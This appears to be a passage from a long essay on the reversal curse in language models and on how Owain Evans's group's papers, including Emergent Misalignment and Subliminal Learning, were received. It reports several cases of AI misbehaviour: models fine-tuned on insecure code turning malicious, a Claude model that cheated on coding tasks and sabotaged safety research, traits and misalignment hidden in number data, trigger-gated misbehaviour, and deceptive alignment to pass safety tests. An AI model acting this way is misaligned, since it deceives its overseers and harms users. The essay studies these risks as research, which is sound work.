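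A shortened version of their example is "Cruise was born in Syracuse, New York, to Mary Lee Pfeiffer." The procedure has four steps:

1. A program for recognising names marks "Cruise", "Syracuse, New York" and "Mary Lee Pfeiffer" as entities.
2. It splits everything else into single words and punctuation marks.
3. It puts all these pieces in the opposite order but leaves the words inside each entity alone. The result is ". Mary Lee Pfeiffer to , Syracuse, New York in born was Cruise".
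4. The model trains on the original and the reversed sentence, at different points in a shuffled dataset.

The model still reads from left to right, but in the reversed sentence Mary Lee Pfeiffer comes first and the model has to predict Cruise later, which the normal sentence doesn't train it to do. The scrambled grammar makes reversed text easy to distinguish from normal text, so the model doesn't start answering ordinary questions backwards. Golovneva and colleagues compare this to learning a second language.

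Step 3 matters because word-by-word reversal would turn the mother's name into "Pfeiffer Lee Mary", and the model would have to learn that this is the same person. In a test with made-up code words, word-by-word reversal gave 95.8% accuracy for two-word names, 16.9% for three-word names and 2.0% for five-word names. Keeping names intact gave 100% accuracy at every length.

A simpler variant needs no program to find the names. It cuts the text at random into segments, reverses their order and puts a marker between them. With segments of up to 25 tokens, most names stay whole at least some of the time, and so do many descriptions. The team tested both variants by fine-tuning a 7-billion-parameter Llama-2 model on the fictitious celebrities. When the model was trained with names first and asked for a name, its score rose from 0% to 89.7% with names kept intact and to 99.0% with random segments.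 When it was trained with descriptions first and asked for a description, its score rose from 4.0% to only 6.0% with names kept intact, because that procedure scrambled the descriptions. Random segments raised that score to 70.0%.

Reverse training gave much weaker results when used in a model's main training. The team trained 1.4-billion-parameter models from scratch and, with no fine-tuning, asked them to name celebrities when given the celebrities' parents. The standard model was right 0.9% of the time and the best reverse-trained model 3.6%. With ten tries, the scores rose to 3.9% and 10.4%. Reverse training improved the scores, but they remained far below the near-perfect ones on invented people, and the models' small size kept all the numbers low.

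Golovneva and colleagues also tested whether reverse training made models worse at other tasks, using nine standard benchmarks that cover common sense, reading and general knowledge.

| Training of the 1.4-billion-parameter model | Average score |
|---|---|
| 2 trillion tokens, forwards only | 49.4 |
| 1 trillion tokens, forwards only | 47.5 |
| 1 trillion tokens, forwards and in reversed random segments | 48.8 |
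| 1 trillion tokens, forwards and reversed by word, with names intact in 5% of the reversed text | 47.6 |

Training on text backwards as well as forwards helps a little if a developer has run out of good text, but a developer with more text would do better to spend the same computing power on that. The best version of the method also differed slightly between tests. Reversing random segments did best on the benchmarks, while the version that kept some names intact did best on the celebrities' parents. Reverse training did no visible harm, so it is attractive to anyone building better models. That makes it awkward for anyone who counts such gains as a downside of publishing safety research.

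Wang and Sun object that all such repairs are "side-stepping" the problem, a word a LessWrong commenter had used for reversed text in 2023. The model has learned each fact twice without learning that one version follows from the other.

### Diffusion models and the reversal test

Researchers also use the effect to compare standard chatbots with a newer design, the masked diffusion language model. This kind of model starts with a text made entirely of blanks and fills them in over several steps, in any order. It is trained on sentences with a random share of the words hidden, which it has to restore. The best-known example is LLaDA, which Shen Nie and colleagues introduced in 2025. Jeon, Shin and colleagues write in *A Theoretical Analysis of Why Masked Diffusion Models Mitigate the Reversal Curse* (2026) that Nie's team reported an advantage at reversal for such models.

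Jeon and colleagues found a gap in the obvious explanation, which Lv and colleagues gave for GLM. Hiding the first word of "A is B" teaches a model to fill the blank in "___ is B", but the reversed question is "B is ___". It isn't clear why practice on one should help with the other.

Their answer, for a model with one layer, is that it stores the link between two words separately from their positions. Let Y be how strongly the word B supports the answer A, and let α be the share of its attention that the blank gives to B. The contribution of B to the score for A is

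α × Y

Training on "___ is B" raises Y. The reversed question uses the same Y with a different α, so the fact is available as long as the blank attends to B when B is on its other side.

In their main experiment, the researchers trained one-layer models on pairs of letters such as *d* and *D*, always with the lowercase letter first, and padded the sequences with zeros. They then reversed the order and tested whether the models could supply the lowercase letter when the uppercase one came first. The diffusion model was right between 34% and 56% of the time, depending on sequence length, while a comparable next-word model was right 0% of the time. Both were right at least 96% of the time in the order they had trained on.

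The theory also predicts that the way a model keeps track of position should affect reverse accuracy, and it did. With sequences of length 10, accuracy was 11.5% with a method that mixes position into the stored information, 43.1% with the method that LLaDA and most current language models use, and 99.8% with a method that only makes distant words count for less. Because the researchers changed just this one component, the results are good evidence for the mechanism.

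There is less evidence from full-size models. Jeon and colleagues fine-tuned LLaDA on facts about parents and children stated in one direction. The probability of the right answer in the other direction rose steadily but stayed lower than in the trained direction. They don't address when a model should not reverse a statement, such as "a white horse is a horse".

The one-layer diffusion model would meet the Berglund team's standard for a counterexample if they had not limited their claim to auto-regressive models.

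### How far the effect holds in 2026

In 2025, Andrew Lampinen and colleagues compared how well models generalise from facts in their prompt and from facts they learn by fine-tuning. They used invented words, as in "femp are more dangerous than glon", so that a model could not already know the answers. The models generalised less well from the fine-tuned facts, which Lampinen's group calls a problem of "latent generalization". This idea largely overlaps with the fellows' distinction between in-context and out-of-context reasoning.

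*The Illusion of Latent Generalization* (Coda-Forno, Wang and Chaudhry, 2026), a study from Munich and Google DeepMind, took its four tests from three of Lampinen's datasets and the fictitious celebrities in *The Reversal Curse*. Models trained to predict the next word still scored close to 0% on all four when tested on facts in reverse. For the three language-based tests, the researchers used Gemma-3 4B, a small open model that Google released in 2025. For the fourth, they trained a model from scratch on 39,800 sequences and held back the reversals of only 200 facts, so it failed despite having many other examples of reversal to learn from.

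Coda-Forno and colleagues got much better results by training models to restore hidden words. BERT, an older model that reads in both directions, reached 86.4% on the celebrities and 60.2% on the invented comparisons. Golovneva and colleagues, by contrast, had cited earlier work by Allen-Zhu and Li as showing that models like BERT don't escape the effect. The findings may differ because the method's success seems to depend on the details of training. On the simplest dataset, Coda-Forno and colleagues used a BERT-like model they had trained from scratch. It succeeded reliably only when they sometimes hid each of the two entities during training, and hiding only the one it would later have to produce was not enough.

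Gemma reads in only one direction, so the researchers gave it each sentence twice, first with a word missing and then complete. Its accuracy reached 45.0% on the celebrities and 16.7% on the comparisons. This result isn't a counterexample by the original definition either, because the description comes before the complete name in the doubled text. When the researchers stopped hiding the name, accuracy fell to 0% for both BERT and Gemma, which confirms that success depends on training to predict A from B.

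They then examined the repaired models' internal states to see whether a fact and its reverse were now stored as one. The states for the two directions were far apart. A simple classifier also confused the step from a fact to its reverse with the step to some other fact, and which other facts it confused with the reverse depended on the training method. The repaired models seem to store two separate entries, which Nanda had guessed in his thread would be necessary. The tests would miss a more complicated link between the two, and the distances are averages over only 20 facts.

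This is compatible with Jeon and colleagues' theory. Their diffusion model uses the same stored link, from B to A, to complete both "___ is B" and "B is ___". The link from A to B is a different number, which the model has to learn separately. Hiding words at random means that a single sentence trains both links.

As of 2026, ordinary next-word training still produces the reversal curse in most controlled tests where the model has to supply the answer itself. The exception is Wang and Sun's experiment, which used no names, whereas chatbots have to work with names. The researchers tested small open models and, in Lin and colleagues' case, Llama-3 with 70 billion parameters. None of them fine-tuned the largest commercial systems of 2026 on one-way facts, so it is unknown whether the effect is as strong in those systems. The original experiments give little reason to expect that size alone would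 help. Users may rarely notice the effect, partly because a chatbot with a search engine can add the facts it needs to its own prompt.

### The aims of the follow-up papers

| Paper | Main aim | Where the researchers worked |
|---|---|---|
| Zhu and colleagues | Explain | UC Berkeley, Meta |
| Lin and colleagues | Explain | Zhejiang University, Alibaba Cloud and others |
| Wang and Sun | Explain and repair | Ohio State University |
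| Lv and colleagues | Explain and repair | Renmin University of China |
| Golovneva and colleagues | Repair | Meta |
| Jeon and colleagues | Explain why a repair works | Yonsei University |
| Coda-Forno and colleagues | Test repairs | Munich universities and institutes, Google DeepMind |

None of the seven papers is mainly about safety, and AI risk does not appear in any of their abstracts or introductions. Jeon and colleagues use "alignment" to mean that two gradients point in the same direction. Safety researchers may still have followed up the result, since the sample includes only papers about reversal, and someone worried about situational awareness would be more likely to study out-of-context reasoning in general.

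The acknowledgements of two of the papers show a connection to AI safety. Zhu and colleagues thank Open Philanthropy for a gift to the Center for Human-Compatible AI, which Russell founded at Berkeley. Wang and Sun thank the same foundation under its new name, Coefficient Giving. Zhu, Jordan and Russell later co-wrote a NeurIPS 2025 paper, *Generalization or Hallucination?*, on out-of-context reasoning in transformers, the subject the fellows were studying before they noticed the reversal curse.

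## Why some papers from the same group spread further than others

After 2023, Evans kept publishing experiments on what language models learn, usually as last author, with a team of junior researchers and a thread on X announcing new work. His later papers can be roughly compared because the senior author and most of the channels stayed the same while the results changed.

The conference venues in the table come from Evans's homepage, and the two *Nature* entries come from the publisher's 2026 press releases. The last column lists the authors who appear on his homepage among the people he has mentored.

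| Paper | First version | Name coined in the title | Result | Venue | Mentees among the authors |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Taken out of context* | September 2023 | None | A model can sometimes act on a description that it met only in training. | Preprint only | Berglund, Tong, Kaufmann, Cooper Stickland (all MATS), Balesni, Korbak |
| *The Reversal Curse* | September 2023 | Reversal curse | A model trained only on "A is B" does not become more likely to produce A when given B. | ICLR 2024 | The same six |
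| *Connecting the Dots* | 2024 | None | A model trained on scattered examples of a function can state the function. | NeurIPS 2024 | Treutlein, Choi, Betley |
| *Looking Inward* | 2024 | None | A model can learn to predict its own answers better than another model can. | ICLR 2025 | Binder, Chua, Korbak |
| *Tell me about yourself* | 2025 | None | A model trained to behave in a certain way can describe that behaviour. | ICLR 2025 | Betley, Bao, Soto, Chua |
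| *Emergent Misalignment* | February 2025 | Emergent misalignment | A model trained to write insecure code sometimes turns malicious on other subjects. | ICML 2025 (talk), *Nature* 2026 | Betley, Tan, Bao, Soto |
| *Subliminal Learning* | July 2025 | Subliminal learning | A model can pick up another model's preferences from numbers the other one wrote. | *Nature* 2026 | Cloud, Le, Chua, Betley |

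Evans's list rarely mentions a programme, so the table marks only the four people MATS lists for the 2023 papers. In a 2024 interview, *Owain Evans on Situational Awareness and Out-Of-Context Reasoning*, he said that most of his projects from the previous couple of years had involved people from MATS.

How far each paper spread is partly a matter of judgement. In a June 2025 interview for the podcast AXRP, Daniel Filan, who now works at MATS and was one of Evans's mentees in 2016, introduced Evans as a co-author of *TruthfulQA* and *The Reversal Curse*, and called *Emergent Misalignment* "maybe your most famous paper". The International Conference on Machine Learning (ICML) also selected *Emergent Misalignment* for a talk. Acceptance alone is weak evidence of how far a paper spread, since conferences also accepted *Connecting the Dots*, *Looking Inward* and *Tell me about yourself*.

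### Three papers that are harder to retell

*Connecting the Dots* is the closest successor to *Taken out of context*. Johannes Treutlein, Dami Choi and colleagues fine-tuned models on documents that each contained a single pair of numbers, *x* and *f*(*x*). One pair is not enough to identify a function. If *x* is 2 and *f*(*x*) is 7, the function could be 3*x* + 1 or *x* + 5. But after training on many such documents, a model could sometimes write the function as Python code, although no document had stated it. The safety worry is that developers might delete dangerous information from the training data and a model might still infer it from what remained.

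*Looking Inward* tests whether a model can predict its own behaviour better than another model can. The researchers ask model A to continue a random string of digits and note whether its next digit is odd or even. They then train A to answer questions like "If you saw this string, would your next digit be odd or even?", and train model B to answer the same questions about A, using the same examples of A's behaviour. The team reported that A still predicted itself better on new kinds of question, which suggests that it has some access to itself that B lacks. Models were bad at the task without this training. Evans told Filan that all the experiments together cost perhaps $50,000, though he wasn't sure.

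In *Tell me about yourself*, Jan Betley and colleagues trained a model to always choose the riskier of two options. When they asked it to describe itself, it called itself bold or risk-taking. It tended to describe "my friend Alice" the same way, unless the training data also included people with other habits. Filan asked how different this was from *Connecting the Dots*, and Evans agreed that the core idea was the same.

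All three results take a paragraph to explain, and they seem remarkable only to readers who know what models normally can't do.

### Emergent misalignment

The most famous of the seven papers began by accident during work on *Tell me about yourself*. The team wanted another behaviour for models to describe, and Evans suggested insecure code, using data from an older Anthropic paper. A model trained on this data described itself as sometimes writing code with vulnerabilities, and it also gave itself a low score for alignment when asked. Betley wondered whether the low score was accurate and began asking the model questions unrelated to code, such as which historical figures it would invite to dinner. Its answers sometimes listed leading Nazis. Evans was sceptical at first, because heavy training on one narrow task can break a model and make its answers random.

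The final experiment used 6,000 coding requests from users who seemed inexperienced. Each answer contained a security flaw and no warning about it. Nature Asia's *Misaligned LLMs may spread bad behaviour across tasks* (2026) reports that, after fine-tuning on these examples, GPT-4o wrote insecure code more than 80% of the time and gave misaligned answers to a set of unrelated questions about 20% of the time. The original GPT-4o gave no misaligned answers to those questions.

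The researchers had selected those unrelated questions, apparently because the model often answered them badly. On the wider set they had preregistered, the rate was 6%. Neither figure measures how malicious the model is, since a malicious model can answer a question about dinner guests innocently, and a deceptive one probably would.

Several control experiments help to identify the cause. A model trained on secure answers to nearly the same requests gave misaligned answers at most 1 or 2% of the time. When the user asked for insecure code for a computer security class, the misalignment mostly disappeared, so flawed code alone does not produce it. The team also compared the model with a "jailbroken" one, trained to comply with harmful requests such as how to build a bomb. The jailbroken model rarely gave misaligned answers to the open questions, and the insecure-code model still refused most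 requests for dangerous help.

Evans's tentative explanation is that GPT-4o plays a character, the helpful assistant, and that training on malicious code shifts the character. Suppose, to simplify, that the model is a mixture of a helpful character and a malicious one, and let *m* be the weight of the malicious one. Then

P(insecure code) = *m* · P(insecure code | malicious) + (1 − *m*) · P(insecure code | helpful)

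If the malicious character writes insecure code 90% of the time and the helpful one 1% of the time (both figures are invented), the malicious character's weight, *m*, must be about 0.89 for the model to write insecure code 80% of the time. If *m* were that high on every subject, the model would probably give many more bad answers about dinner guests than the team saw. The weight must therefore depend on the prompt, and the experiments support this. Misaligned answers were much more frequent when the prompt looked like the training data. When the researchers trained a model to write insecure code only after a trigger, it also misbehaved on other subjects only after the trigger.

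This leaves open why training shifts the whole character instead of teaching one bad habit. In *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026) varied the learning schedule to see whether a model could learn only the habit. They found no strong case of a model that fitted the training data equally well but stayed better aligned elsewhere. Fine-tuning also changed the model's internal activity in partly the same way on the training prompts and on the unrelated questions, as we would expect if both reflected a shared character.

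The LessWrong post *Replicating the Emergent Misalignment model suggests it is unfiltered, not unaligned* argues instead that fine-tuning strips away the controls OpenAI added and returns GPT-4o to something closer to a plain predictor of internet text, which includes plenty of hateful text. Two comparison models make it doubtful that this is the full explanation. Training on secure code should also wear away OpenAI's controls, and the jailbroken model had lost many of its restrictions, yet neither model produced much praise of Nazis. The effect also appears in models that were never trained on human preferences and so have fewer such controls to lose.

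Other groups soon extended the result. *Activation Steering Induces Emergent Misalignment* (2026) recounts how researchers produced the effect in Qwen, Llama and Gemma models by training them on bad medical advice, risky financial advice or dangerous suggestions for extreme sports. They could even do it with a rank-1 adapter, the smallest version of a common cheap method of fine-tuning. In place of a full grid of weights W, this method trains only two lists of numbers, *a* and *b*, and uses

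W + *b a*ᵀ

For a grid with 4,000 rows and 4,000 columns, that means 8,000 trainable numbers instead of 16 million.

In a later interview with 80,000 Hours, a careers organisation, Evans described a more realistic version of the experiment from Anthropic. Its researchers trained a Claude model on their usual coding tasks but included some that it could pass by cheating. As the model learned to cheat, it began to misbehave in ways unrelated to coding, and it tried to sabotage real safety research when they used it for that work. This version addresses the most obvious objection to the original experiment, that nobody would train a model on thousands of deliberately flawed programs.

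### Subliminal learning

Companies often train a new model, the "student", on text from an existing one, the "teacher". Alex Cloud, Minh Le and colleagues asked whether a student picks up traits of its teacher that never appear in the text. They told GPT-4.1 to love owls, had it write sequences of numbers, and trained another copy on only those numbers. According to Nature Asia's *LLM traits can leak into other models through hidden signals in data* (2026), the student named its teacher's favourite more than 60% of the time, compared with 12% for a student whose teacher had no favourite.

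The press release presents the two figures as though they covered every animal and tree the team tried. A report by the Spanish news agency EFE, *Los modelos de IA pasan "subliminalmente" rasgos no deseados*, gives them as the result for owls, one of ten animals and trees whose rates all rose considerably.

The team then used a misaligned teacher, and the student's answers became harmful as well, although the researchers had removed numbers with bad associations, such as 666. In a lesser-known experiment in *Emergent Misalignment*, Betley and colleagues had trained a model on number sequences full of 666, 911 and neo-Nazi codes, and it became misaligned, though only when the questions resembled the training data. The filter in the later experiment matters because it was meant to remove such sinister meanings.

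The effect occurs mainly when teacher and student are the same model. The signal in the numbers therefore probably depends on that model's internal workings, since a different model should also be able to learn a code that any careful reader could work out. Inspecting the data would then be a poor defence. Cloud and colleagues acknowledge that a liking for owls is a very simple trait and that they don't know how more complex ones would transfer.

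### Evans's account

In the interview, Filan asked Evans whether *Emergent Misalignment* deserved its fame or whether he wished people would pay more attention to his "less-beloved-children papers". Evans said some papers are easier to summarise than others. He thought *Taken out of context* was a good paper, but said it was "somewhat harder to explain the import of the experiments". He also found *Looking Inward* harder to explain than *Emergent Misalignment*, whose result surprised researchers, fitted in a tweet, and made sense to people who follow AI without doing research.

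He also thought the attention was partly deserved. Researchers had worried for years that training might produce unintended misalignment, but had few examples to study. The best known was "Sydney", the early Bing chatbot that behaved erratically in public, but Microsoft published nothing that would let outsiders investigate it. In this case, anyone could download the code and data and try the experiment on another model.

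This account is plausible, but Evans gave it after he knew which papers had succeeded. In the 2024 interview, he had called the uptake of his work "kind of hard to predict in advance". He thought then that *TruthfulQA* had the most follow-ups. It drew them for a different reason, since it provides a test that other people can run on their own models.

Evans's own interests didn't determine which paper spread further. In a LessWrong comment, he called the reversal curse "a basic result once you start exploring this space". He was less interested in it than in the general question of which inferences models can make from their training data, the subject of *Taken out of context*.

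### What the comparison can separate

In two pairs of papers from the group, the second paper grew out of something the team noticed while working on the first, and became much better known. *Taken out of context* and *The Reversal Curse* appeared within weeks of each other and had almost the same authors. *Tell me about yourself* and *Emergent Misalignment* both came out in early 2025. Both use the insecure-code data and have Betley, Bao, Soto, Anna Sztyber-Betley and Evans as authors.

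A growing audience may help explain why *Emergent Misalignment* spread further than *The Reversal Curse* had, though it can't explain a gap between papers released close together. In a spring 2025 workshop talk, also called *Emergent Misalignment*, Evans supposed that a bunch of people had already seen the paper on Twitter. One blogger, in a post with the same title, introduces him as known for *TruthfulQA* and the reversal curse and credits him with a record of "surfacing uncomfortable truths". A researcher with that reputation gets attention that an unknown one may not.

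*Subliminal Learning* had a further advantage because Anthropic had co-authored the research and shared Evans's announcement of the *Nature* version on its own account (Anthropic, 2026). The post had 436,600 views there by the time an aggregator copied it. Evans had opened his 2023 announcement with a question about George Washington, but he opened this one, in April 2026, with the news that *Nature* had published the paper.

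The pairs are less useful for testing the other explanations, because the second paper in each has both a coined name and a simpler result. There is also a selection effect, because a team usually gives a side finding its own paper only if it can stand alone. Both second papers had therefore been selected for simplicity before anyone outside the team read them.

Surprising specialists isn't enough to make a paper famous. Evans informally polled alignment researchers before *Connecting the Dots*, and they expected most of its results not to work. He and his colleagues also surveyed researchers before releasing *Emergent Misalignment*, and they too failed to predict the result, but only *Emergent Misalignment* became famous. Its result may be more surprising to other people, who don't need to know anything about fine-tuning to be startled that a model trained on a coding task started expressing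 admiration for Hitler.

The three papers in the table with a coined name in the title spread furthest, but the names may not be the reason. Only a single, definite result can be named, and such results are easy to retell anyway. The reversal effect is still the better evidence that a name helps, because three groups found it and only one called it a curse, though that group also gave it a separate paper.

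Names such as "emergent misalignment" and "subliminal learning" probably did more to organise research than to attract the public. Researchers put "emergent misalignment" in the titles of follow-up papers, as Zhang and colleagues did, which lets others find them. News editors often leave the names out of headlines. Scimex's *AIs behaving badly* has neither "emergent" nor "misalignment" in its title, and Live Science's *'The best solution is to murder him in his sleep'* introduces "subliminal learning" only in the text.

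Open code and data explain little by themselves, because the team had also released code for *The Reversal Curse* and *Connecting the Dots*. The amount of work needed to see the effect may matter more. Someone repeating *Emergent Misalignment* can fine-tune one model, ask it who should come to dinner and recognise the result at once, whereas repeating *Looking Inward* requires two models and a comparison of their scores. Yet the insecure-code data worked less reliably on the weaker open models that most outsiders could afford to study. Later datasets, such as the bad medical advice, made the effect easy to produce in those models, so existing interest in the paper was part of the reason it became easy to reproduce.

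People also disagreed about what the finding meant. Filan told Evans that some AI safety researchers, including the famously pessimistic Eliezer Yudkowsky, had taken it as good news. They reasoned that if a little bad behaviour makes a model bad in general, a little good behaviour might have the opposite effect. Evans was wary because models often generalise in unexpected ways. As with Marcus and Nanda in 2023, the disagreement gave people a reason to keep discussing the paper after it was announced.

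### A safety term in a scientific journal

*Nature* published the two papers in January and April 2026 under plainer titles, "Training large language models on narrow tasks can lead to broad misalignment" and "Language models transmit behavioural traits through hidden signals in data". The new titles omit the coined names that came before the colon in the originals. The journal may prefer titles without such names.

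The word "misalignment" stayed, however. This AI safety term describes the result as a failure to make a model do what people intend, so the paper reached a general scientific journal with the safety concern still in its title. The press release conveys the same concern without the term, referring to models "trained to behave badly". Pablo Haya Coll, a computational linguist in Madrid who commented on the paper for Science Media Centre Spain, explains the finding before adding that the authors call it "emergent misalignment".

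*Taken out of context* also had a safety term in its title, "situational awareness", but it did not reach the same readers. A reader of that paper has to connect a chatbot that answers in German with a future model that deceives its testers. In *Emergent Misalignment*, the harmful answers are the experimental result, and even a reader who has never heard of alignment can see what is wrong with them.

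## Whether the general framing helped or weakened the work's bearing on alignment

*The Reversal Curse* reached machine-learning researchers without mentioning AI risk, and readers who care about alignment disagreed about whether it helped their field. Some say the general framing led more researchers to work on questions that matter for alignment. Others say it weakened the work because researchers took up the finding but not the question that had led to it.

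Both can be true at once. Let N be the number of researchers who take up a finding, and q the share of them who go on to work on something that matters for alignment. With *g* for a general framing and *s* for a safety framing, the general framing broadened the work if

N_g · q_g > N_s · q_s

and diluted it if

q_g < q_s

A critic who shows that most researchers ignored the safety question has shown that the general framing diluted the work, but not that alignment lost anything by it. Suppose, with invented figures, that a general framing attracts 200 researchers, 5% of whom turn to a question that matters for alignment, while a safety framing attracts 20, of whom 40% do. Ten people would then work on alignment questions under the general framing, compared with eight under the safety framing. If the 5% were 3%, only six would do so under the general framing.

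Nobody can measure how the general framing affected the work's bearing on alignment, because the team published the reversal result with only one framing. The closest comparison is *Taken out of context*, which had almost the same authors but reported a different result.

### Safety language in the two papers

| Part of the paper | *Taken out of context* | *The Reversal Curse* |
|---|---|---|
| Title | "Situational awareness" | Nothing on safety |
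| Abstract | Models that do well on safety tests and act harmfully after release | Nothing on safety |
| Introduction | Safety tests that fail silently | Logic, and patterns in training data |
| Background | A subsection on risks from advanced AI | No such section |
| Experiments | Includes a toy case of a model exploiting its reward | Celebrities and instructions |
| Future work | Includes a test related to deceptive alignment | Other relations, one-way facts in training data, practical impact |
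| List of contributions | No information hazard review | An information hazard review |

In *Taken out of context*, Berglund and colleagues describe two ways in which a misaligned model, one with goals its developers did not intend, could defeat a safety test. It could exploit flaws in the test, for instance by writing answers that persuade the particular people grading it, whether or not the answers are true. Or it could behave exactly as an aligned model would until the test is over, which researchers call deceptive alignment.

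They also suggest an experiment on the second possibility. Researchers would train a model on examples of good behaviour, with inputs from one source, then test it on inputs from a subtly different source. They would look for a model that still behaves well on inputs from the first source but misbehaves on the new ones, even though no training example showed misbehaviour. A machine-learning researcher looking for a follow-up project would find this safety experiment among the suggestions.

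Berglund and colleagues end *The Reversal Curse* by suggesting that future work explain the effect, test other relations (such as "The cup is on the table" and "The table is under the cup"), search training data for facts that appear in only one order, and measure the practical impact. None of these projects is directed at alignment. The word "safety" appears in the names of organisations, such as the Center for AI Safety, which provided computing hardware, but it plays no part in the paper's argument.

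The authors had framed the first paper around situational awareness because it was their motivation and they hoped to encourage others to work on it, though they expected the framing to cause confusion. On LessWrong, they defended the second paper as a contribution to understanding language models, and did not describe its framing as a way to reach academics. A simpler explanation than strategy for the difference between the two papers is that the reversal result has no obvious safety content, since the models in it neither take a safety test nor learn anything about themselves.

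The LessWrong post repeated the paper's introduction, so alignment researchers didn't get a safety argument either, unless they read the comments. Few readers of the conference paper will have read those comments. One paragraph in the paper's discussion section could have given the argument to both audiences, and its omission is the best textual evidence that the general framing diluted the work's bearing on alignment.

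The comments under the two posts differ in the same way. Under the first, one reader suggested keeping alignment research out of training data, because a model that has read how a test works might pass it without having seen the test itself. An author replied that this might conflict with using AI to do alignment research, and that a filter would probably catch 99% or 99.9% of the material but not all. Another reader asked whether developers could make a model unlearn its situational awareness. Much of the discussion under the second post was about the meaning of "is" and about reversing text. The two posts appeared on linked sites within the same month, so the difference probably comes more from the papers than from the readers.

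### What one-way learning could mean for a safety test

In his longest reply under the LessWrong post by Berglund and colleagues, Evans gave the safety argument that the paper leaves out. Three research projects, including the team's own, had found that models can draw some conclusions from their training data without help from the prompt. That made it useful to know which conclusions they cannot draw. He wanted to understand how these inferences relate to "emergent goals or deception" in language models.

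He did not work through an example, but a footnote in *Taken out of context* suggests one. Berglund and colleagues imagine telling a model in the prompt that it is taking an alignment test with examples from "Smith et al." The name would make it easy for the model to recall the paper and cheat. A real test gives the model only the questions, so it would have to recall the paper from those alone.

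Let *t* be the name of a test, *x* a typical question from it and *s* the way to pass it. If the training documents name the test first, the model learns

*t* → *x* and *t* → *s*

but during the test it needs

*x* → *t* → *s*

The first of these two steps goes in the opposite order from the training data. A model with the reversal curse might therefore describe the test in detail when someone names it, but fail to recognise the same test while taking it.

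This is an inference from the two papers, and neither team tested it. It would apply mainly to new or obscure tests, because documents about a famous test will state the facts in both orders. But new tests are the ones developers most want to keep models from recognising. Evans similarly argued that a recent scientific discovery may appear in few documents.

A model could get around the obstacle by writing out the tests it knows and comparing each with the prompt, much as GPT-4 found Tom Cruise by listing celebrities and their mothers. Human overseers could then read the list. *Taken out of context* notes that written reasoning would make such schemes much easier to catch, so a limit that forces a model to reason in writing helps its overseers.

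The two papers also found different effects of scale. In the first, accuracy rose with model size, which suggests that larger models will get steadily better at this kind of inference. In the second, the largest GPT-3 model was no better at reversal than the smallest. The authors wanted to help forecast situational awareness, and a forecast based on the first paper alone would have missed a step, reversal, that did not improve with model size.

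More immediately, a developer who wants to find out whether a model has learned a dangerous fact, or whether retraining has removed it, has to test in both directions. A model that cannot name the substance that matches a description may still be able to give the description when given the name.

One LessWrong reader took the reversal curse as evidence against some people's view that a language model simulates whoever would have written the text in its prompt. The reader argued that if this view were right, a model that knows "A is B" should answer the reversed question, because it would be simulating someone clever enough to do so. The reader conceded that the view might be a straw man, and couldn't reconcile the failure with the earlier experiment in which models combined facts from two documents. The author who replied couldn't fully explain it either, and added that the earlier success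 required at least ten paraphrases of every fact.

### Alignment methods that depend on a limitation

Leo Gao, an alignment researcher, gave the fullest defence of the paper in that thread. He praised it for clearly showing a case of poor generalisation that was probably typical of a wider class. He also warned against concluding from the limits of current systems that machine learning cannot lead to artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI about as capable as people across most tasks, or that AGI is far off.

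He starts by predicting that an AGI told that A is B will probably also know that B is A. He infers that current models must fail because of some property, which he calls X, that a future model will lack. The change may come suddenly or through a new algorithm, so researchers cannot count on seeing it coming on a graph. Any alignment method that works only because of X will then stop working. He concludes that researchers should distrust such methods and may be able to identify them by experiment.

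Gao suspected that models store many facts in what database designers call denormalised form, with separate copies for different contexts. A company's database is denormalised if, for example, it stores the same address twice for two people who live together. This makes the address faster to look up, but someone can correct one copy and miss the other. If the two people share a single record, one correction updates the address for both. Gao thought that if models do store facts in separate copies, it would be fairly easy to train one to be extremely incoherent in a small set of cases. He expected this to be harder once models store each fact in a more unified way.

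Suppose a developer trains a model to act as if it knew nothing about safety tests while taking one, but to still use that knowledge when users ask about them. This may work only as long as the model uses separate copies of the knowledge in the two contexts.

He had a similar worry about attempts to read a model's beliefs. Researchers might claim to have found a model's internal feature for truth, but the model might have separate mechanisms for text that makes a false claim and text in which someone has selected the wrong answer. A lie detector built on the first mechanism could miss a lie that involves only the second.

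Later work fits Gao's suspicion but complicates his argument. Wang and Sun blame the reversal curse on inconsistent and entangled concept representations, which is close to what Gao had guessed. Coda-Forno and colleagues found in 2026 that models trained to reverse facts still seemed to store the two directions separately. If so, a model can lose the visible limitation and keep X. Developers would then have to look inside the model to tell whether a method that depends on X is still safe to use, because the model's answers would no longer show it.

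Gao's argument is sound, but it applies to any limitation of current models, so it gives no special reason to study this one. He also didn't name an existing alignment proposal that depends on one-way storage. He added that researchers may be wrong about what an AGI will be able to do, since the GPT models had turned out surprisingly useful despite failures like this one.

### Which readers each framing reaches

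In *Owain Evans on Situational Awareness and Out-Of-Context Reasoning*, Evans said that academics are on average more sceptical about applying safety terms such as "situational awareness" and "self-awareness", or even the word "knowledge", to language models, and tend to suspect hype. He thought this might change as models became more capable of acting on their own. *The Reversal Curse* avoids the problem because a sceptic can accept all its results without agreeing that a model knows anything about itself.

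Safety terms had a different effect on people whose job is to test models. In 2024, Evans and others released *Me, Myself, and AI*, a set of about 12,000 questions in 17 tasks, and used it to measure situational awareness in 19 models. In one task, a model has to work out which stage of development a prompt belongs to. In another, the prompt contains one instruction for AIs and a different one for humans, so the model has to use its knowledge that it is an AI to follow the right one. Evans said that AI companies and government safety institutes were interested because such a test would fit the evaluations they already ran under their safety policies. There are far fewer of these readers than academics, but some influence whether a company releases a model.

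Evans gave his advice about publishable papers when asked whether alignment researchers should present their work to more of the machine-learning field. He reasoned that readers need the detail and rigour to trust a result, and did not argue that a larger audience would do more for safety. His advice therefore neither favours nor discourages mentioning AI risk in a paper.

The original question is easily lost in the follow-up papers on reversal. Lin, Fu and colleagues introduce the effect as a prime example of "inherent limitations when facing seemingly trivial tasks". Wang and Sun hope that understanding it will help improve models' generalisation and robustness. The follow-up papers lack safety aims, as the claim of dilution predicts, but a sample of papers about reversal would miss anyone who had moved on to the broader question.

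At least one group, Zhu, Jordan and Russell, moved from the reversal curse to out-of-context reasoning. This is the clearest sign of broadening, though Russell had been writing about AI risk for years and didn't need the reversal curse paper to interest him in it. Evans said in 2024 that more of the work on out-of-context reasoning had come from academia than from AI companies, though he noted that companies leave some of their research unpublished. He also said that the team's 2023 work may have influenced some of the work on out-of-context reasoning, but didn't specify which of the two papers he meant.

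The group's later safety work, including the project that led to *Emergent Misalignment*, mostly grew out of the first paper's question. The reversal result is not obviously part of that line of work. Its clearest use in safety research so far is as a known limit on the inferences models draw from their training data.

### The "obscurely-framed capabilities result"

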